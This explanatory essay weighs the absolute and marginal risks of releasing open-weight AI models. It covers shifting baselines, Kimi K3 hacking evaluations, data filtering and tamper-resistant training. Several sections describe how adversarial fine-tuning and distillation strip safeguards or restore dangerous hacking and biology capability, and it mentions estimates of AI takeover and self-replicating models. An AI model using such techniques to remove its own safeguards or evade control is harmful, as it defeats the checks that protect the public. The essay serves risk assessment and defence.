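Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI asked how dangerous an attacker could make the model (its absolute risk) and how much danger it would add beyond that of the open models already available (its marginal risk). Both answers favoured release, but they could easily have conflicted. Developers and their critics disagree about which should decide whether a company releases a model it cannot take back. Someone who looks only at marginal risk would let a company publish a dangerous model if similar ones were already available, while someone who looks at absolute risk would hold it back regardless of what rivals had released.

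### What each developer compared its model with

Marginal risk is the risk a model adds over a baseline, so it depends on the baseline as much as on the model. Zuckerberg used a search engine as the baseline, both at the 2023 Senate forum and in his 2024 letter. Over time, it becomes harder for a developer to show that a model adds little risk over a search engine, because models improve much faster than the web does at explaining a failed experiment to an amateur.

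Meta used a broader baseline in its 2025 framework. It defined uplift studies as experiments in which the control group has only existing resources, "such as textbooks, the internet, and existing AI models". Each new model therefore strengthens the control group in the next study. Meta's "net new" criterion, which limits the framework to outcomes that nobody can yet bring about, has a similar effect. If a rival published a model that made a catastrophic attack possible, the attack would no longer be net new. The wording would then allow Meta to drop the attack from the framework just as it became a real danger, though Meta probably didn't intend this.

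OpenAI compared gpt-oss with the rival open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. It also compared gpt-oss with its own hosted model, o3, mainly to judge absolute risk.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses a baseline with no language models. It estimates each step of an attack from historical rates and past cases, then estimates it again for an attacker who has a model. With this baseline, the effects of ten successive releases show up as one large difference instead of ten small ones.

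| Baseline | Who used it | What raises it |
|---|---|---|
| A search engine | Zuckerberg | More dangerous information online |
| Textbooks, the internet and existing AI models | Meta | Any new model, open or hosted |
| Rival open-weight models | OpenAI | Any stronger open release |
| No use of language models | *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* | Only changes outside language models |

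Meta's definition doesn't separate hosted models from open ones, although the difference matters a lot for a permanent release. If a hosted model has a dangerous ability, its developer can still reduce the risk. Once another company releases the weights of an equally capable model because the ability is "already available", nobody can reduce that risk any longer. The fairest baseline for a release of weights is what people can already download, so OpenAI chose its baseline well.

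*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) instead recommends the most intensive testing for open models that exceed the best closed ones, and lighter measures for those well below. The framework comes from Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, and Z.AI, the Chinese developer of the GLM models. Under its approach, an open model of a given ability would need less testing as closed models improve, even though it would be no safer. The framework partly makes up for this by recommending lower capability thresholds for open models than for closed ones.

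### Why OpenAI gave added harm more weight

OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* says that the lack of "meaningful post-release interventions" led its researchers to give "differential harm" more weight than in earlier releases. Differential harm is the change in malicious capabilities relative to existing technologies. The paper does not explain why the lack of interventions justifies giving it more weight.

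The developer of a hosted model controls its dangerous abilities for as long as it runs the model, so it can reasonably ask how dangerous the model is and whether the safeguards contain it. A developer that publishes weights decides once, and the effect of that decision is the difference between releasing the model and withholding it. If attackers can already download an equivalent model, withholding this one does not hinder them. Whatever the release does add is permanent, so the developer should measure it with particular care.

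This argument supports measuring marginal risk, but it is a poor reason to accept a high absolute risk whenever the marginal risk is small. Because open releases are permanent, any risk a new model adds will last, and the baseline for judging later models cannot fall. That baseline includes every published model, even those whose developers tested very little.

OpenAI required gpt-oss to stay below High capability and also not to significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models. The comparison with other open models was therefore an additional test that gpt-oss had to pass. Justifying a release by comparison becomes dangerous when a developer drops the limit on the model's own capability. Google had leaned that way with Gemma, justifying its release mainly on the grounds that people already had more capable systems.

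### A baseline that moved during the assessment

OpenAI's conclusion that gpt-oss added little marginal risk depended partly on Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, which came out while OpenAI was still assessing gpt-oss. If OpenAI had released a very similar model in June, as it originally planned, that release would have counted as adding more risk.

A developer can therefore make an unacceptable release acceptable by waiting for competitors to release similar models. A company that applied the comparison strictly would only follow others, and if every company did so, open models would hardly advance, though in practice some company goes first. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, called OpenAI's approach "a moving target". They pointed out that DeepSeek and Alibaba released open models of similar capability within weeks of gpt-oss, without presenting comparable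 evaluations. Those models then became part of other developers' baseline, so a careful developer's standard came to depend partly on what less careful ones had released.

In OpenAI's defence, a baseline should reflect the models already available. A company that ignored Kimi K2 would have overestimated what its own release could change. But even an accurate comparison with the previous best open model doesn't show how much open models have advanced in total, and someone needs to track that too.

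### Fourteen small steps

Small increases in risk can add up to a large danger. In an invented example, researchers can score how much a model helps someone planning a mass-casualty attack, and everyone agrees that nobody should publish a model that scores above 100. The best open model scores 60. Each new release scores 3 points more than the last, and developers consider any increase of up to 5 points small.

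| Release | Score | Added by this release | Position relative to the danger line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 63 | 3 | 37 below |
| 7th | 81 | 3 | 19 below |
| 13th | 99 | 3 | 1 below |
| 14th | 102 | 3 | 2 above |
| 15th | 105 | 3 | 5 above |

After n releases the score is 60 + 3n, which first exceeds 100 at the fourteenth release. Each developer can truthfully report that it added only 3 points, including the fifteenth, whose baseline is already 102. The marginal test therefore gives no reason to stop even after open models have exceeded 100. If the models were hosted, the fourteenth developer could withdraw its model and bring the best available score back to 99, but published weights can't be withdrawn, so the score stays at 102.

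Developers could avoid this by also measuring from a fixed point. Suppose they agreed that open models should never score more than 30 points above the original 60. The tenth release would score exactly 90, and the eleventh would exceed the limit.

The danger line can also rise if society gets better at preventing attacks or recovering from them. If better defences raised the line by 1 point per release, the gap would close by 2 points per release, and the twenty-first release would be the first to cross. If they raised it by 3 points per release, no model would cross. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that stronger defences could keep marginal risk low even as models improve. But it warns that companies or regulators must first set a stable level of tolerable risk, to avoid what it calls a "boiling frog" scenario.

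Tse and colleagues define a release as crossing the threshold when the danger it creates exceeds what society's defences can absorb. The same model could therefore be acceptable in a well-prepared society but not in a poorly prepared one. That makes the threshold difficult to apply to open weights, because people in both kinds of society can download them.

In the limitations section of *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, OpenAI's researchers wrote that developers should consider absolute as well as marginal risk, because otherwise a series of releases might push open models to High or even Critical capability "even without any clear step change improvements". They also thought that if progress continued at a similar pace, even small open models might reach High capability, and that safe releases would then need new ways to stop users from training models for certain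 tasks.

The main difficulty is the lack of an agreed threshold for acceptable risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no established mechanism for checking developers' decisions about acceptable risk before release. OpenAI had published its definition of High capability in biology, but not which test results would put a model at that level.

### Greenblatt's estimate of when open release becomes too costly

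Ryan Greenblatt, the AI safety researcher who was mostly satisfied with OpenAI's biology tests of gpt-oss, quantified the absolute risk in *When is it important that open-weight models aren’t released?*. He wrote it after Anthropic said in 2025 that it could not rule out that its hosted model Opus 4 would significantly help people with basic technical training make biological and similar weapons.

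Greenblatt estimated that open models with that ability would kill about 100,000 people a year in expectation. In most years they would kill few or none, but they would slightly raise the chance of a pandemic that kills millions. He thought they would raise the annual chance of a pandemic like Covid, which killed around 30 million people, by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. An increase of 0.1 points would add 30,000 expected deaths a year, so his total implies either an increase of about a third of a point or some pandemics deadlier than Covid. He called the estimate quite uncertain, since it depends on how many competent bioterrorists there are.

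He estimated the damage at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year and doubted that the ordinary benefits of open weights were that large. To match the damage, open weights would have to add roughly 0.1% to 1% more to economic output than the same models would if offered only as hosted services.

Nevertheless, Greenblatt thought the benefits of releasing such models probably outweighed the deaths. He estimated a roughly 30% chance that AI systems would eventually take control from humans. He thought open weights reduce that danger because they let researchers outside the big companies study and alter the models and make the public more aware of what AI can do. He would not campaign for release, though, because it meant accepting "a large tax in blood" for an uncertain reduction in a later risk.

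He thought publishing weights would probably become bad once models could speed up progress in AI algorithms by about 1.5 times, or could copy themselves and survive without human help. He also expected the biological risk to become much higher once models could significantly accelerate research into new weapons.

One reader objected that safety researchers had barely used DeepSeek's largest open models and mostly worked with much smaller ones. If so, developers could keep their strongest models private and still preserve most of the benefit to research by publishing small ones. Greenblatt agreed that the benefit was uncertain but expected researchers to use bigger models over time. The objection is serious because his case for accepting so many deaths depends on research that can only be done with the dangerous models.

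He compared a world with such open models to one in which nobody publishes them and hosted models have good safeguards. His 100,000 deaths are therefore the deaths that result from making the ability freely available, whoever does it. If each company were responsible only for the deaths its own release added, the first to publish would be responsible for nearly all of them. A second company that published an equal model a month later would be responsible for almost none, although its model alone would have been enough to cause them.

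### How far open models had come by 2026

In July 2026, the British and American governments' AI testing institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, examined Kimi K3 days before the Chinese company Moonshot was due to release the model's weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2, the best open model at hacking in June, and step 28.5 for the most capable American models.

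Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. A year earlier, OpenAI's fine-tuned gpt-oss had failed to complete any of five simulated networks. The networks were different, so the results are not directly comparable, but open models had clearly improved a lot. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended business systems by itself if given initial access. Real networks may be harder, because the simulated one had no active defenders and did not penalise the model for setting off alarms.

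Kimi K3 appears clearly more capable than GLM-5.2 but less capable than the hosted American models. However, the evaluators had turned off the American models' external safeguards, which ordinary users cannot do, whereas Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. Kimi K3 therefore probably added more to what an attacker could do than the comparison with the American models suggests.

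Moonshot AI's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, came close to the best hosted models at programming. The *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* gives it a score of 65.7% on a test of coding agents, compared with 66.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Moonshot offered it as a hosted model on 23 October and promised to release the weights by 4 November.

Moonshot also held back some of the model's hacking ability. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reported that the company had removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data so that the release would not push the limits of freely available models. Moonshot published these results from its own test of exploiting real software flaws:

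| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

This is a good example of marginal risk actually constraining a release. Moonshot accepted a score 9.5 percentage points lower, which left its model slightly behind DeepSeek's instead of slightly ahead. But the released model still solved more than twice as many tasks as Moonshot's release from three months earlier. K3.1 Pro added nothing to the hacking ability of open models beyond what DeepSeek's model already provided, yet open models as a group had improved a lot since July, in steps much larger than 3 points.

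By publishing scores for both versions, Moonshot also told outsiders more than DeepSeek and Alibaba had in 2025, if Özcan and colleagues were right about those two companies' releases. But the scores only describe the model as Moonshot trained it, and an attacker with suitable training data might restore some of the missing 9.5 points. A test like OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning would help show how many.

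### Whether withholding one model changes anything

A company may find that its new model is above any sensible danger threshold when an equally dangerous model is already on Hugging Face. Withholding the new model would then hurt only legitimate users, because attackers would use the other one. Özcan and colleagues describe a similar case from 2025. Anthropic had flagged a potentially high weapons risk in Opus 4, a closed model, yet anyone could download DeepSeek's updated R1, which scored higher on general benchmarks. They noted that those benchmarks don't measure weapons risk, so the two models may not have been equally dangerous.

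The argument also has a national version, in which users who want open weights will use Chinese models if American companies withhold their weights and Chinese companies do not. *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Zuckerberg had criticised American "restrictions" that benefit "foreign labs".

The argument that equivalent open models already exist is strong for a company that is following others, but the company in the lead cannot use it. The lead changes often. GLM-5.2 was the best open model at hacking in June 2026, Kimi K3 overtook it in July, and by October DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash was well ahead of Kimi K3 on Moonshot's test. The argument could not justify any release that raised the baseline.

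Critics also reply that a company that releases a model openly because others have gives the next company the same reason to do so. On this view, a developer should consider the precedent it sets as well as what its model adds to those already available. Özcan and colleagues suggested that OpenAI's delay of gpt-oss might become an important precedent for testing open models before release.

The evidence that one developer's precedent influences others is mixed. DeepSeek and Alibaba did not follow OpenAI's example within weeks, but by late 2026 some Chinese developers had become more careful. Besides Moonshot's cuts, Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages, as Tse and colleagues describe. Vetted security partners tested it first, wider hosted access followed, and Z.AI published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. The framework that Z.AI helped write also calls for worst-case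 tests under adversarial fine-tuning, like those OpenAI ran, as a necessary step before open release. This does not prove that OpenAI's example was the cause, since the companies had their own reasons to worry about hacking.

Greenblatt was not persuaded by the argument from precedent. He thought that campaigning against early releases meant large fights over models whose release might do more good than harm, with doubtful gain. He also guessed that large companies and governments would mostly stop publishing weights voluntarily once models became as capable as he feared. Relying on that is risky because, as Zhang notes, commercial and geopolitical pressures discourage any single developer from holding back.

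Withholding a model matters most when its developer is ahead, because the baseline then stays where it is until another company catches up. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* put the best open models less than a year behind the best closed ones, and the leading open developers are closer than that to each other. Withholding a model would probably give defenders months rather than years to prepare.

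## Whether a test before release can cover the years after it

OpenAI tested gpt-oss with the tools and training methods of mid-2025, but people can keep using the weights for as long as somebody has a copy. A developer can only test with the methods that exist when it decides whether to release a model. Critics respond that the decision also covers later years, when users may get more out of the same weights than any tester could before release.

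The developer can repeat the test next year, but once the weights are public it can no longer act on the result.

### What can improve while the weights stay the same

| Change after release | Effect on a copy downloaded years earlier |
|---|---|
| Better tools and reference material | The model can look up things it never learned |
| Better agent software | The model loses track of long tasks less often |
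| Better fine-tuning data and methods | Users can add skills that the developer's test did not bring out |
| Cheaper computing | The same money buys more attempts or more training |
| A stronger new model | None, unless somebody uses the new model to train the old one |

Agent software could make a large difference to how well a model hacks. OpenAI's researchers found that gpt-oss failed mostly because it managed time poorly and used tools clumsily. A year later, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the open model GLM-5.2 in a simulated attack of 32 steps. The model kept pace with a leading hosted model as far as step 11, then stalled. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that such a stall may reflect a lack of hacking skill or an inability to sustain a long plan. If the problem is planning, the same weights might get further with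 better software.

The effect of cheaper computing is easier to calculate. In the earlier hypothetical example of a model that tends to repeat its mistakes, ten attempts gave a pass rate of 51%. If computing becomes four times cheaper, the same budget pays for 40 attempts and the pass rate rises to 76%, even though the model is unchanged.

### Later measurements of released models

No published study appears to have repeated OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning of gpt-oss with newer methods. There are also very few similar tests to repeat. In March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning before release.

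Two studies of other systems give some idea of how large the gains can be. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) let a hacking agent improve itself repeatedly, without outside help, within a fixed budget of eight hours on one high-end chip. Its score on InterCode CTF, a set of hacking puzzles, rose by more than 40% relative to its starting score. That much computing would cost $16 to $32 at the prices implied by thezvi's estimate for training gpt-oss.

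Google had used the same puzzles to test Gemma 2. The same proportional improvement would raise its result from 34 puzzles to about 48, still fewer than Gemini 1.5 Pro had solved. Since the puzzles are also easy, the gain would hardly have changed Google's conclusion. But the gain is large for so little money, and Google's published result includes no margin for such an improvement.

In the second study, *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*, Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned released models on a hosted model's answers and measured the effect in a hazardous area of chemistry. Fine-tuning closed about 39% of the gap between Llama 3.3 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude's safeguards bypassed. For example, if Llama had scored 20 and Claude 70, fine-tuning would have raised Llama's score to about 40.

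An AI judge, which scored the answers, agreed with human specialists on 88% of the pairs they compared but marked answers down for only about half of the errors the researchers had planted. Nobody tried to follow the instructions either, so the study doesn't refute Meta's judgement that Llama 3.1, a close relative of the model studied, posed little chemical risk. But it shows that Meta's test left out something important, since Meta had not described fine-tuning the model for chemistry.

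The gain also grew with the ability of the hosted model, so each stronger hosted model may be more useful for training weights published years earlier.

### When a company does the retraining

According to METR, the scope of OpenAI's study did not include a biology start-up that retrains gpt-oss and publishes the result. This case becomes more likely over time. Such a company could have its own laboratory data, specialists on staff and a commercial reason to keep improving the model.

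Something similar happened with hacking in 2026, although the original developer did the retraining. Constantin describes Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro as K3 with much more training on top. Without the cuts to its hacking ability, the retrained model solved more than two and a half times as many tasks as K3 on Moonshot's test of exploiting software flaws.

Moonshot had not set out to train a model that could hack. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, summarises the company's explanation that the model's hacking skill grew steadily as Moonshot scaled up later training across hundreds of kinds of task. Some of the skill came from security material in the general training data, and some from security exercises among those tasks.

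A small fine-tuning test may not show the lasting upper limit of a model's abilities. OpenAI found that practice at hacking barely helped gpt-oss, which fairly described what a modest amount of extra training could do. The Kimi models suggest that a much larger amount, spread over many subjects, may do far more.

The comparison is limited because Moonshot has its own data and training software, and the two companies used different tests. It is also unclear whether Moonshot started from the exact weights it had published or from an earlier internal version.

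In July, UK AISI and CAISI found K3 well behind the leading models at hacking. By December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that K3's retrained successor matched a leading hosted model from June on three new simulated networks. The July finding was still correct about K3 as supplied, but it would have been a badly wrong forecast of what a company could soon build from K3.

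### The argument that old weights become obsolete

The best reply for the developers is that hardly any serious attacker will use old weights. By late 2026, someone looking for a hacking model could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, so they had little reason to spend months improving gpt-oss. Most advances that help an old model, such as better agent software, also help its successors, so the old model stays behind and attackers would lose almost nothing if OpenAI could delete every copy of gpt-oss.

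On this view, the safety of the next release is what matters, and its developer can test it with the newest methods. AISI estimated in July that the leading open models were four to seven months behind hosted ones at hacking, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. A test that remains valid for a year might therefore be good enough, because better open models will have replaced the tested one by then.

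Newer open models can also be cheap to run. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro and about $85 with the hosted Claude Opus 4.5, which got further in the attack.

But a less capable model is sometimes more convenient. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which take up about 1.4 terabytes even when stored at half a byte each. They would fill 18 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, while gpt-oss-120b runs on one. Renting a larger model from a hosting company may attract attention, so an attacker who wants privacy might run an older, weaker model themselves. The older model's advantage will shrink as developers release better small models.

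The argument holds for most hacking, where the required skill rises as defenders fix old flaws. It is less convincing for harms that require only a fixed level of skill.

### Harms that need only a fixed level of skill

A fraudster whose 2023 model already writes convincing letters gains little from a later model that is better at mathematics. Likewise, an offender who generates sexual images of children, a far worse misuse, has little need for a better model once the images look real. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making this synthetic material. Developers can filter the training data of later generators, but that doesn't affect the copies already in use.

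The difficulty of reproducing a known disease agent also stays roughly constant, at least compared with that of breaking into a computer. An old model that falls just short of what the task requires may therefore become capable enough as tools improve. Better medicine or tighter control of materials would reduce this risk.

Suppose novices need help worth 100 points to carry out such a project. A company releases a model that scored 85 in testing, and better tools then add 4 points a year, so the model passes 100 during the fourth year. If new open models improve by 20 points a year, one of them will pass 100 within the first year, and the old model's progress will hardly matter.

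But that defence depends on other companies publishing models above the danger line. The permanence of earlier releases therefore matters more as developers get better at controlling later ones. If those companies withheld such models, or found a way to remove the dangerous knowledge, the old weights could become the best available to attackers in the fourth year.

### Filtering the training data

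Developers cannot add protections to copies that have already been downloaded, so any protection against later improvements has to be in the weights from the start. Özcan and colleagues note that the EU's Code of Practice acknowledges this difficulty and encourages developers to focus on pre-release safeguards, documentation and warnings to downstream users.

The most promising safeguard is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. In the 2025 paper *Deep ignorance*, Kyle O'Brien and colleagues tested this by filtering material related to biological threats out of the training data. According to Casper and colleagues, the filtering significantly reduced what the models knew about the subject, and the models resisted thousands of steps of later fine-tuning, each a small adjustment of the weights after the model processes a batch of examples. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing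 used for training, though it discarded many harmless documents.

Results since then have been mixed. Casper and colleagues, who include O'Brien, conclude that filtering training data works best when it covers an entire scientific field, and less well for narrow topics or general tendencies such as toxic language. OpenAI reduced the biology data used to train gpt-oss, with no clear effect.

Even thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, so a model's protection against fine-tuning depends on how hard it is to obtain suitable training material. Casper and colleagues consider it unclear whether this is much of an obstacle. A good collection of such material published in 2028 would work on weights released in 2025.

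The other weakness is that a model can use information it wasn't trained on. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered model could still answer questions about biological threats when given a textbook or paper containing the answer. Such sources become easier to supply as search tools improve. A model without this knowledge may still be worse at finding and judging sources, as a layperson is, but Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this in large models.

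### Moonshot's removal of hacking material

Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot removed security-related data from the general material used midway through training and from the exercises used later, but kept the ordinary programming tasks. This is a useful test of filtering in a field where attack and defence require much of the same knowledge.

In the test Maier describes, the model received the source code of real software with a recently disclosed flaw, along with a short hint, and had three attempts to exploit the flaw. Moonshot's cuts lowered the model's success rate by 9.5 percentage points, to 81%. This removed about a sixth of the improvement over K3 that the extra training would otherwise have brought.

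The reduction is real but small. General programming skill probably accounts for much of the remaining score, and Moonshot could not have removed that skill without ruining the product. The company did not report how quickly fine-tuning would restore the lost points, and much of the missing material is ordinary professional literature.

According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), Moonshot's principle was to avoid publishing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". The company said K3.1 Pro remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. Because this baseline includes hosted models, it would allow a release that gives attackers abilities they previously couldn't download.

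On Moonshot's own test, K3.1 Pro scored slightly below a DeepSeek model that people could already download. But AISI called K3.1 Pro the first open-weight model to match Mythos 5 on AISI's new simulated networks, so the release probably did increase what freely available models could do in longer attacks. The release still satisfied Moonshot's principle, because Mythos 5 was not Anthropic's most capable model.

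Permanence may not have been Moonshot's only motive for cutting the training data. The week before the announcement, China had proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malware and restricting tools that search for software flaws. Moonshot had presumably made the cuts before then, though it may have expected the rules. The company also argued that open models help organisations check their own software, including old systems that get little attention. Removing more hacking knowledge would have made K3.1 Pro less useful for that work.

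### Resistance to tampering

Another approach leaves the dangerous knowledge in the training data and tries to make the finished model hard to alter. In *Tamper-resistant safeguards for open-weight LLMs* (2024), Rishub Tamirisa and colleagues proposed a training method in which the developer simulates attempts to fine-tune the safeguards away and adjusts the weights so that those attempts fail.

If this method worked reliably, it would nearly solve the problem of permanence. OpenAI's researchers listed it among the methods developers might need if open models approach High capability.

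The evidence on durability is discouraging. Later that year Xiangyu Qi and colleagues examined such defences in *On evaluating the durability of safeguards for open-weight LLMs*. Casper and colleagues cite that work, among others, as showing that protections which withstand some kinds of tampering can fail against others. They also report a wide difference between what inventors and outsiders find:

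| Who tested the defence | How much adversarial fine-tuning it withstood |
|---|---|
| The people who proposed it | Often thousands or tens of thousands of examples |
| Outside teams | Several hundred steps at best |

The table mixes counts of examples and steps, and one step can use many examples, so it exaggerates or understates the difference depending on the study. The outside figure of several hundred steps is still better than ordinary safety training, which tends to fail within dozens, but it is a modest obstacle for someone with unlimited time and no developer watching. Methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency, which makes it less attractive to honest users.

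Casper and colleagues note that developers have trained these defences against only a narrow range of attacks. Training against more kinds might help, but developers can't train against attacks that nobody has invented yet. An attacker in 2029 can use any method published by then against a model released in 2026, whose defences will not have changed.

Such protections are still useful. If filtering or tamper resistance adds a year of expert work to an attack, most would-be attackers will give up or choose another model. But a developer should rely on these protections only to delay attacks, and should not publish a model that would be unacceptable once they failed.

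### Testing released models again

Researchers could settle much of this disagreement by testing a few widely used open models every six months with the best tools and fine-tuning methods then available. Rerunning the original test each time would show whether a higher score came from better methods or from a change in the grading. AISI plans to keep evaluating leading open models, but testing the newest models doesn't measure how much more capable the old ones become.

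The questions would have to stay private, since a model with a web browser could otherwise find the answers. TroubleshootingBench, which OpenAI built from unpublished laboratory procedures, would work well if OpenAI kept it private and let outsiders use it. Testers could publish their scores and withhold their training recipes, just as OpenAI withheld the details and weights of its maliciously fine-tuned models. They would also need a threshold that stays fixed between rounds of testing.

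There are far too many models to test them all. Özcan and colleagues counted more than 200,000 text-generating models on Hugging Face in July 2025, many of them presumably variants of others. A testing schedule should therefore include both the original of each chosen model and its most capable retrained versions, because attackers may use a start-up's improved copy instead of the original. Meta listed better monitoring of released models as a subject for future research, and testing those versions would be a practical place to begin.

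Llama 2 would be a good model for a first trial because it has been public since July 2023. Testers could apply late-2026 methods to it now and measure more than three years of change, without waiting for gpt-oss to be out that long. If Llama 2's biology scores had barely changed, developers could reasonably trust a careful test with a small safety margin. If the scores had risen by 20 points, a model that passed its own test by 5 points would be a poor candidate for permanent release.
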